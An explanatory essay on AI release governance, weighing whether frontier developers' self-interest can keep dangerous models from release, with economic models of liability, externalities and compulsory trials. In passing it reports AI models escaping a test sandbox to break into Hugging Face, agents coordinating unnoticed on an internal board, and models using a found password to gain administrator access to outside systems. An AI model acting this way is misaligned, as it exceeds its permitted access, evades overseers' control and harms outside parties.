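# Can AI Companies' Self-Interest Keep Dangerous Models from Release? The Case For and Against Government Oversight

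## What a release decision is and who makes it

A release decision is an AI company's choice about who outside the company may use a new model, and on what terms. An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Its core is its weights, a huge set of numbers fixed during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train models at or near the current highest level of capability. They mostly decide for themselves what to release, and people disagree about whether that is safe.

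Suppose a frontier developer trains a model and tests it before release. The testers find that it can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, faster than any human team. Attackers could use it to shut down hospitals or banks. An ability like this, which could cause mass harm, is called a dangerous capability; the other standard example is helping someone make a biological weapon. But customers would pay well for this model, and defenders could use the same skill to find and repair the flaws. What should the company do with the model, and should it decide alone?

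Anthropic faced roughly this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organizations. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model more widely.

### The options, and whether a company can undo them

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to AI systems into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. For a model with a dangerous capability, there are four main options.

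The company can keep the model for internal use only, with its own staff using it to write code or run experiments, for instance. This is not strictly a release, and it is the easiest option to reverse because the company can switch the model off. But switching it off does not undo any harm the model has already done. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reported that the attack involved around 700 AI agents and over 17,000 separate actions in one weekend. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.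 Someone could also steal a model's weights and keep the copy permanently.

Restricted access means release to a vetted group only. In June 2026, the Trump administration had security concerns about GPT-5.6 and asked OpenAI to stagger its release, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The weights normally stay on computers the company controls, and customers send requests through an interface. Researchers call this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes its appeal as letting the developer enforce rules of use, monitor users and revoke access. The company can therefore reverse the release, but a customer who has already used the model to find a hundred software flaws still has the list. Vetting can also fail. Just Security cited reports that unauthorized users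 had gained access to Mythos within weeks.

General access with safeguards opens the model to anyone with an account. In plans it first published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of protection for models at this level:

- access controls suited to the expected users;
- classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen requests and answers as they pass;
- slower monitoring that looks for misuse afterwards;
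- a rapid response when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting the model past its safeguards.

The company can still tighten these controls or withdraw the model, though by then other businesses may have built products on it. Some of the capability may also have leaked through unauthorized distillation, in which one developer trains its own model on the answers of another's, and withdrawing the original doesn't affect the copy. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes large campaigns of this kind.

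In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did in January 2025. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Just Security describes such a model as "beyond anyone's power to withdraw." Open weights also have advantages. Outsiders can study the model freely, and Solaiman notes that closed release concentrates power in the few companies that hold the systems.

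The order of the options matters because a company can move through them one step at a time but can never reverse the last one. If a company starts with restricted access and turns out to have been too cautious, it has lost some revenue and the public has waited for a useful tool, but the company can still correct the mistake.

A company can also wait, even before the model exists. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that news outlets described differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training,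 the first and largest phase of building a model, by at least six weeks and left its current products alone. Such a delay postpones the release decision but doesn't settle what the company will do once the model is finished.

### Who decides inside a company

A frontier developer's safety framework is a published policy on how it will make release decisions, including which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Much of a typical framework consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law requires the company to keep. If a café stops offering the free refills it advertised, customers may complain or go elsewhere, but the city won't step in as it could over bad hygiene. The distinction between voluntary commitments and legal requirements is not always sharp. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy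 laws in California and the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. In-house experts first draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The two officials then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Afterwards, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic designed so that its members would have no financial interest in the company. The board and the Trust therefore don't ordinarily vote on the decision.

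They do vote when the company relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own model adds little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. Requiring more people's approval makes sense here, because "others are doing it anyway" is an easy excuse. Anthropic also promises an outside review if a report on a "highly capable" model is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge it. A model is "highly capable" roughly if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, a threshold that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "a very high bar."

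OpenAI's decision process has more steps. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. OpenAI gave that committee authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new structure for raising capital. The agreements allow directors to consider only OpenAI's stated mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

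Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its questions had held up other releases, and that it had met no pushback. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, still doubts the committee's oversight because its members are part-time and the group found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them. Every director of the supervising nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the board of the company it supervises.

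Investors have no vote in either company's procedure, but they have influence because a company needs a great deal of their money to train its next model, and its chief executive knows what they hope for. They sometimes welcome a delay, as when Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the one in November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Employees have no vote either, but they can object, and at Anthropic at least 200 of them see the full risk report.

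### What only the company knows

Boards, trustees and regulators depend on information that the company produces. Before release, outsiders can test a model only if the developer gives them access. Tech Policy Press notes that outside audits are often limited because private companies control most of the data and computing power an auditor would need. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses unreleased models and the review a model goes through before staff may use it, but the company decides what to redact in the public version. It has good reason to redact some details, since a precise account of how a model attacks software would help attackers.

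OpenAI's framework relies heavily on the company's own judgment. OpenAI, which built the model and will earn money from it, runs the tests, weighs the results in what it calls a "holistic judgment," and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It "may" ask outside experts for their view.

The company can also be unaware of what its models are doing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal board since May 12, 2026. A team noticed in May but did not understand what it meant. In late June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly announced the attack.

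### The self-interest argument

One case for leaving these decisions with companies is that a company's own interest will make it careful. The magazine City Journal has called self-regulation the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures" on AI. The argument from self-interest has four premises:

1. A disastrous release would hurt the company that made it.
2. The company can foresee this before it releases the model.
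3. The company will act on what it foresees, and hold the model back or restrict it.
4. The same is true of every other developer capable of building such a model, and will go on being true.

If all four hold, nobody will release a model that does mass harm, and letting the government forbid releases would add cost and delay for no benefit.

Premise 1 is true as worded, but it is too weak to support the argument. A company weighs its expected loss against its expected gain, so the disaster would have to hurt the company enough to outweigh the profits from release. Critics who point to uncompensated harm deny that it would. They call such harm an externality, which means a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a man who burns his garden waste saves himself a trip to the dump, but his neighbor bears the damage when the smoke settles on the laundry.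 Similarly, if a model helped someone shut down a country's hospitals, its developer would suffer, but the patients would suffer far more. A risk that looks worth taking to the company can therefore be a terrible one for everybody else.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not recognize an attack by its own models while it was happening. This gives some reason to doubt premise 2, that the company can foresee the damage, because a developer that missed such an attack might also misjudge what a release would do. The doubt is only partial, since testing does catch a good deal.

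The objection from competition concerns premise 3, that the company will act on what it foresees. A developer may see the danger clearly and release anyway, because it expects a rival to release something similar next month and thinks it would only lose customers by holding back. Anthropic makes a version of this objection in its own policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally. When it is clearly ahead, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas,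 2026) takes the change in policy as proof that competition is preventing safety. That conclusion is too strong, because Anthropic's November delay came while rivals were close behind, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. But the delay lasted only six weeks, and a longer one would be a much stronger test of premise 3.

Premise 4 is the most demanding because it must hold for every capable developer, year after year. If ten companies could each build the dangerous model, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of holding it back, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 60 percent. People who worry about a change of leaders are questioning this premise, since a board can replace a careful chief executive and a new company can catch up with the old ones. Just Security asks what would happen if the next such model came from a company whose leaders looked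 at the same capabilities and chose "broad, rapid deployment."

### Acting responsibly and being reliable

Anyone can check the claim that today's companies act responsibly against their record so far. Whether the public can rely on them is a separate question, because it depends on what they would do in situations that have not yet come up, such as when a rival is two weeks from release and money is running out. Someone can accept that the companies have acted responsibly and still reject the idea that the public can rely on them. ARI does so when it calls Anthropic's restraint with Mythos "responsible, yet ultimately voluntary." Just Security likewise finds the decision reasonable, and says the public should feel relieved by it but not protected.

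A company's past good conduct is evidence that it is reliable, especially if the company gave something up to act well. That evidence is weaker if the company will face heavier pressures than it has before. Doubts about companies are not enough to justify government control, because regulators can also be ignorant or self-interested. The useful comparison is between companies and regulators as they really are. Anthropic itself says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and determine which of their safety arguments are adequate.

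## How a company's own interest can hold a release back

The self-interest argument applies even to a frontier developer that cares only about money. Such a company will hold back a dangerous model if it expects to lose more than it gains by releasing it. The argument therefore depends on how much the company would lose from a release, and how.

### The release rule

Call the company's gain from a release G, the chance that the release leads to a disaster p, and the company's own loss in that disaster L. A company that wants the highest expected profit holds the model back when

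p × L > G.

Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would ruin the company, which is worth $500 billion. The expected loss is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. That is five times the gain, so even a selfish company would hold the model back. It should refuse any release with the same $1 billion gain if the chance of ruin is above 1 in 500.

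A company with more to lose should be even more careful. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). For a company of that size, a $1 billion gain justifies at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of ruin. A start-up worth $2 billion would face an expected loss of only $20 million at the original 1 percent chance of ruin, so it would release the model for the same gain.

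The company can also delay the release to make the model safer. Suppose three months of work on safeguards would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1 percent but cost $200 million in lost sales. Releasing at once is worth $1 billion minus an expected loss of $5 billion, or negative $4 billion. Never releasing is worth nothing. Releasing late is worth $800 million minus an expected loss of $500 million, or $300 million, so the selfish company does the safety work first.

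How much a company loses by delaying a release depends on how much it gains from being first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assumed that the first company to market has at least a moderate advantage. But they acknowledged that this advantage may not exist in AI, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If it doesn't, a company loses less by delaying than their assumption implies.

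L leaves out everyone else's losses, but it could still be very large.

### What a disaster would cost the company

Business customers probably put the strongest commercial pressure on a company to hold back a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. A hospital group, for example, has to consider its patients and its legal risk, so it may well switch to a competitor if it learns that attackers used its supplier's model to shut down other hospitals.

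Such a loss could hurt a frontier developer more than an ordinary software company, because the developer has promised so much money to its suppliers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, went through the prospectus that Anthropic published before first selling shares to the public. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Its customers, meanwhile, can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could also trigger defaults on other agreements. A developer in this position could therefore be in serious trouble long before its last customer left. (The same bills also give it a reason to release products that sell.)

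Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has argued that customers reward safety. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. Video of a dummy flying through the windshield is alarming, but a buyer who learns that the carmaker then improved the car may be more willing to buy it. In her view, companies like Anthropic set something close to minimum safety standards through the products they sell. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has made a similar pitch to business and government customers. CIO Dive quoted him as saying that the company doesn't see safety "as being in conflict with having the best model."

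This argument works well for faults that hurt the buyer. A bank wants a model that won't leak its clients' details, and it will pay for one. But the bank has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, unless it fears being caught up in any resulting scandal.

A company can also lose customers by being cautious. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company now warns investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

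Advertising safety can also remind customers of danger, as airlines discovered long ago. They avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work because these might make people think of a crash (Fortune, 2026). According to an aviation security expert, the industry stopped using the word "safe" in its advertising altogether after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, killing 270 people. Airlines still have strong reasons to avoid crashes. But if AI companies also decide not to mention the danger, customers will have little basis for judging safety until something goes wrong.

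Lawsuits are another cost. People harmed by a model can sue for damages, and the company can't count on an insurer to pay for the worst cases. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. This strengthens a company's incentive to hold back a dangerous model, because it would have to pay uninsured damages itself. The incentive is limited, though, because a company can't lose more than it has, and claimants must first show that its model contributed to the harm.

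A disaster would also invite harsher regulation. Nolan lists nationalization, a government takeover of the company, among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. A developer that wants to keep making its own decisions therefore has a reason to avoid causing a disaster. This incentive is weakened because new rules would fall on the whole industry. The company that caused the disaster would bear only part of the burden, and a rival already prepared for strict rules might even gain customers.

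Employees can act earlier than anyone else to stop a dangerous release, because some of them see the test results while the model is still inside the company. Customers and courts usually learn of the danger after the release. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and a competitor would gladly hire most of them, so a threat to leave can affect the company's decision. It is hard to predict how many employees would make that threat, since those who own shares also profit from a successful release.

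Finally, a release that goes wrong could damage the reputations of the company's leaders. Anthropic lists damage to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a business risk. An investor with shares in a hundred companies barely notices when one of them fails, but chief executives can't spread the risk to their reputations in this way, so they may refuse a gamble that shareholders would take.

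So far we have assumed that the company cares only about profit, which Askell and colleagues describe as a kind of "worst case scenario." They don't find this assumption plausible, because people who run companies usually also care about not hurting anyone. A company's structure can make it easier for them to act on such motives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires the company's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The founders also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, so impatient investors can't easily overrule them. Neither arrangement requires anyone to hold back a particular model.

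### The race to the top

All these costs fall on the company that releases a dangerous model. Dario Amodei argues that market pressure can also make a company's rivals more careful, through what he calls a "Race to the Top." He is not talking about building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. As Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the process works roughly like this:

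1. A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it.
2. Some candidates choose that company over its rivals because of the practice. Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.
3. After hearing this a few times, the rivals become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.
4. The rivals adopt the practice too, and the whole industry becomes a little safer.

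A rival that notices it is losing good engineers has a reason to respond, even without a change of heart. Amodei says that rivals respond "almost without fail," and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests in a market can end up serving the public.

He acknowledges that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real." He also admits that although the leading company can do the most to raise other companies' standards, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field and leaves everyone less time for safety work.

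Amodei has watched many recruits make this choice, so his account deserves some weight, but he is also describing his own company's strategy. The mechanism probably works much better for some practices than for others. Publishing a safety report costs little, so a rival may well do the same to win over a few researchers. Holding back a finished model could cost the rival billions of dollars, so it might prefer to lose the researchers, or to serve the customers that the cautious company turned away.

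Anthropic's plans fit this pattern. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed pacing, which means slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company would not slow down alone. He thought it would accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, but wanted anything more to apply across the industry. The delay in November went somewhat further than Mowshowitz expected. Still, Amodei proposes legislation on both embedded evaluators and pacing in his essay, so he evidently doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough.

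The race can also stall because safety is valuable. If customers pay extra for the safest model, its maker has a reason to keep its safety methods secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" and points to self-driving cars, where researchers found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. The evidence from AI companies is thinner. Current and former employees say that some safety research stays unpublished, but that may be because writing papers takes time or because the details would help attackers.

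### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Economic theory gives some support to the idea that competition can make companies safer, though not necessarily the companies that build the models. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. Sometimes the model gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, and the agency pays for the mistake.

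The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee and decides how much safety training to add itself. Finally, the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / N^β,

where N is the effective amount of safety training behind its model, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for too little training, and β describes how quickly more training reduces mistakes. More training always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before.

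Tsoy found that the competing firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, which help it win customers from its rivals. The firm gains from this, but the industry as a whole does not. Because every firm has the same incentive, together they spend more on safety than they would if they could agree on a common level.

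The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how similar their products are, γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A firm's profit is more sensitive to its own costs than the industry's profit is, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, the firms aim for about 53 percent more safety training than would maximize industry profit. That may still be too little for the public. It is about 3 percent less than the level that is best for firms and consumers together, and Tsoy's main measure of their combined benefit doesn't directly count the harm accidents do to consumers.

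The provider has the opposite problem. When it makes the model safer, every firm benefits, but the provider earns only what it can recover through fees. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the provider $8 million and save the firms $12 million, and the provider can recover half of that saving. It would get back only $6 million, so it wouldn't make the improvement, even though the provider and the firms together would be $4 million better off. The firms could solve this by paying for the work jointly, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy therefore concludes that the provider may invest too little in safety.

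The provider in Tsoy's analysis corresponds to a frontier developer, which also decides whether to release a model. Tsoy assumes that the provider's reputation doesn't suffer when the model fails, which is too pessimistic for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that sell under their own names. However, the analysis covers only everyday mistakes, not catastrophic risks. It supports Daniela Amodei's claim about what business customers want, but it doesn't show whether a developer would hold back a model with a dangerous capability.

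### When self-interest is enough

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, looked at what makes companies in other industries develop products responsibly. They named three main sources of pressure: the market, liability law and regulation. For the market to work well, several things must be true:

- The company knows how safe its product is.
- Customers can find out too, either before they buy or from the harm the product does.
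- Customers prefer safer products and act on that preference.
- The company expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time.

They thought AI met these conditions less well than most products. AI customers are much like airline passengers, who can't check the software that flies the plane. The developer may not understand its own model well enough to predict how it will fail, and an overconfident developer will unintentionally spend too little on safety. Customers could wait to see which models cause harm, but that is a bad way to find out that a model can cause a catastrophe.

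Defenders of self-regulation might answer that drug companies also profit from being first to market, yet they don't all compete by cutting safety tests. Askell and colleagues explained this example by arguing that older industries bear more of the cost of their failures, because regulation, industry rules, lawsuits and the market have together raised the minimum safety a company can get away with. If so, the good behavior of drug companies is weak evidence that AI companies will behave well without such rules. But Askell and colleagues also warned that badly designed rules can increase the danger, which is a fair reason for some people to prefer self-regulation.

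A possible disaster will worry a company only if people could see the harm and trace it to that company soon enough to matter.

Some harm is easy to see, such as a hospital being unable to open its patient records, but a theft of data may go unnoticed for years. The law can help make problems visible by requiring a company that sells shares to the public to describe its risks to investors. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then changed system settings. But these disclosures are written for investors. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

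Investors don't seem to have been very frightened, either. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," but the company's shares opened 34 percent above their initial price. Perhaps investors thought the chance of a disaster was tiny, or that a catastrophe for humanity would make their losses on one stock unimportant. In either case, the warning alone did not cost the company much money.

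Tracing harm is harder when several companies sell similar models. If criminals use AI to attack a bank, investigators may never learn which model they used. Suppose that, in the earlier example, there is only a 1 in 5 chance that anyone would trace the disaster to the company. The company's expected loss then falls from $5 billion to $1 billion, the same amount it stands to gain.

Timing can then change the company's decision. A biological weapon might take years to make, and companies, like most people, care less about a distant loss than about an immediate one. If the company discounts future losses by 10 percent a year, losing $500 billion in ten years counts as losing about $193 billion today. Together with the 1 in 5 chance of being caught, this brings the expected loss below $400 million. The company now releases the model, although the danger to the public is the same as before.

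Askell and colleagues were especially concerned about sudden progress. A company whose new system was years ahead of everyone else's might gain a huge advantage before customers or courts had time to respond. They argued that in that case, checks before release would probably work better than penalties afterward.

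## Harm that the company does not pay for

A hypothetical frontier developer has no rivals, knows the exact risk of everything it does, and always acts on that knowledge. It has finished a model that would earn it $8 billion. Releasing the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $2 trillion in harm, nearly all of it to other people. The disaster would also ruin the company, which is worth $500 billion.

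Under the release rule, the company compares its $8 billion gain with an expected loss of $5 billion (1 percent of $500 billion) and releases the model. But society's expected loss is 1 percent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion. On average, the release makes the company $3 billion better off and everyone together $12 billion worse off.

This company will release the model whenever the chance of disaster is below 1.6 percent, but the release is good for society only if the chance is below 0.4 percent. Better testing wouldn't help, because the company already knows the risk.

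A release can also benefit people outside the company. If the model were worth $15 billion more to its users than they paid for it, the total benefit would be $23 billion and the release would be worth the risk. A company could even be too cautious. If it stood to earn only $4 billion, it would hold the model back no matter how much users would gain. The externality argument therefore doesn't rule out every risky release. It is most convincing when the possible harm is many times what the company is worth.

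In the example, the company can pay for at most a quarter of the harm. Its owners don't have to make up the rest because of limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put in. Someone who bought $10,000 of shares loses at most $10,000, even if the company's victims are still owed $1.5 trillion. The rule is useful because few people would buy shares if they could lose their house over a decision they had no part in. But it also means that the owners keep the profits from taking a risk like this, while people outside the company bear most of the loss.

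### Choosing how novel a model to build

Before the company decides whether to release a model, it decides what to build. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) studied this earlier choice in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, using an economic model of one developer and N identical households.

The developer chooses its AI's level of novelty, ℓ, where zero means no change from existing technology. The product's usefulness, u(ℓ), increases with novelty, but each step adds less than the one before. Development costs f(ℓ). Nobody knows in advance how much harm the AI will do, but the expected harm, σ²(ℓ), rises at an increasing rate with novelty because a radically new system could hold more surprises than a small update to a familiar one.

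The harm reaches every household, including those that never bought the product, and the developer suffers it just as one household does. As the only seller, the developer charges the most that customers will pay, so it receives the whole benefit. If it sells to everyone, it gets

[u(ℓ) − σ²(ℓ)]N² − f(ℓ).

(The N is squared because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a product with more users is worth more to each of them, and also does more harm to each person.)

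Now imagine a planner who cares equally about everybody. The planner would maximize

[u(ℓ) − (N + 1)σ²(ℓ)]N² − f(ℓ).

The only difference is the factor N + 1, which counts the harm to all N households and to the developer. Each of them should keep adding novelty until one more small step is no longer worth its cost. For the developer, that point comes when

[u′(ℓ) − dσ²/dℓ]N² = f′(ℓ),

and for the planner when

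[u′(ℓ) − (N + 1)dσ²/dℓ]N² = f′(ℓ).

Here u′ and f′ are the extra usefulness and extra cost of one more small step, and dσ²/dℓ is the extra expected harm. The developer subtracts only its own share of that extra harm, while the planner subtracts everyone's. The developer can still profit by going past the point where the planner would stop, so it builds something more novel and more dangerous than it should.

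The size of this gap is exaggerated. With 100 million households, the developer would ignore almost all the harm, but a real company would also lose customers, staff and its reputation. Customers also keep some of the benefit, which could make a real company too cautious. But the direction of the gap is right for any company that receives most of the benefit and bears only a little of the harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues then let the developer run a trial, in which a small group uses the product first and everyone learns exactly how harmful it is. Such a trial is closer to restricted access than to laboratory testing. The planner wants a trial whenever the expected harm σ² is above u/(N + 1), but the developer wants one only when it is above u. The same thresholds apply to the harm that the trial reveals, so if that harm falls between them, the developer releases a product that the planner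 would withdraw.

A trial can also make it sensible to build something more ambitious. In one numerical example, the developer chose a novelty of 0.6 and released the product without a trial, because it would have lost sales while it waited. A planner would have chosen only 0.16 if it had to release without a trial, but 10.7 with one, because it could then withdraw the product if the results were bad.

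### Approval, liability and compulsory trials

Guerreiro and colleagues compared several rules by asking which of three choices would come out as the planner wanted.

| Rule | Best novelty? | Best choice about a trial? | Best choice about final release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No | No | No |
| Regulator controls trials and releases | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer pays for all harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
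| Developer pays, but never more than its revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Compulsory trial only | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory trial, and developer pays up to its revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The results for compulsory trials hold only when a trial is worth its cost.)

Approval alone is not enough because it comes after the developer has chosen what to build. Even an approved product does some harm, and the developer still ignores the harm to others when designing it. Making the developer pay for all harm fully solves this problem, because its profits then rise and fall with the planner's measure of welfare. But a developer with limited liability has less to lose from a very large harm, so it takes too much risk at the start.

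A compulsory trial removes much of the advantage of limited liability. Once the developer knows that damages would take all its revenue, it has nothing to gain from a release. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that a compulsory trial combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when trials take up only a small part of the product's life. Under this arrangement, the developer wouldn't need the regulator's approval to release.

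This conclusion depends on the trial revealing all the harm, which is a lot to expect for a model with a dangerous capability. Ten thousand ordinary customers could use a model for months without any of them trying to make a biological weapon, and the one person who would try might sign up only after general release. The analysis also assumes that the regulator can measure the harm and that the developer can withdraw the product after the trial, which is impossible with open weights. Guerreiro and colleagues found that when nobody can test or withdraw a product, a legal limit on novelty is enough if the regulator sets it at the right level.

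Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles changed their recommendation in a later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they assumed that trials leave some uncertainty and that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. Optimism weakens even unlimited liability. Suppose the company in our example believed that the chance of disaster was 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Even if it somehow had to pay the full $2 trillion after a disaster, it would expect to pay only $2 billion, and would still release the model for $8 billion.

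A tax on expected harm, charged in advance, would work only if the regulator knew how optimistic the company was. The ideal tax is higher for more optimistic companies, so every company would have a reason to appear less optimistic than it is.

In this version, the best policy is for the regulator to decide whether a trial is necessary and then use the results to approve or block a wider release. Approval works better here than in the earlier finding because the developer starts with a finished product, so approval doesn't have to influence how novel the product is. Approval may therefore work well for models that already exist but be less effective at influencing which models companies build next.

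Approval also does well partly because Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the company's optimism were correct, the regulator would be blocking useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators but don't disagree greatly with them about the risk, and courts can enforce payment.

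Optimism matters even more when there are several companies. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that liability could have a similar effect on AI, because the companies most eager to release would be those most convinced, however irrationally, that their models were safe.

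### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this changes people's behavior before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 as if it would cost $30,000, because that is all they can lose.

This leads people to do risky things that they shouldn't do at all, and to take too little care when they do them. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility may build the plant anyway and then spend too little on safety.

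Suppose a company spends x on safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster to p(x). If the disaster would do harm H, society wants the company to minimize

x + p(x)H.

A company with assets y, smaller than H, minimizes

x + p(x)y

instead, as long as it is neither especially afraid of risk nor fond of it. The smaller y is compared with H, the less the company spends.

A court could make the company in the earlier example pay no more than the $500 billion it is worth. Suppose safeguards costing $4 billion would cut the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. They would be worth buying for society, because they would reduce expected harm by $10 billion. But they would reduce the company's expected liability by only $2.5 billion, so a company that considered only its liability would not buy them.

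This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would count these safeguards as reasonable care, the company would spend the $4 billion on them to avoid its entire expected liability of $5 billion. Shavell found that, for this reason, the negligence rule can make a company with limited assets more careful than strict liability does.

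But the company still releases the model. The release earns $8 billion, but it is expected to cause $10 billion in harm even with the safeguards, which cost another $4 billion. Because the company has met its legal duty, it does not have to pay for any of that harm. Negligence law can therefore make a release safer but fail to prevent one that should not happen at all.

A company without enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy insurance, even though an insurer could pay what the company can't. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear.

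The government could make insurance compulsory. A fair premium for covering the full $2 trillion would be $20 billion, and the company wouldn't pay that for a release worth $8 billion. If someone were willing to sell the policy, compulsory insurance would stop the bad release without any official forbidding it.

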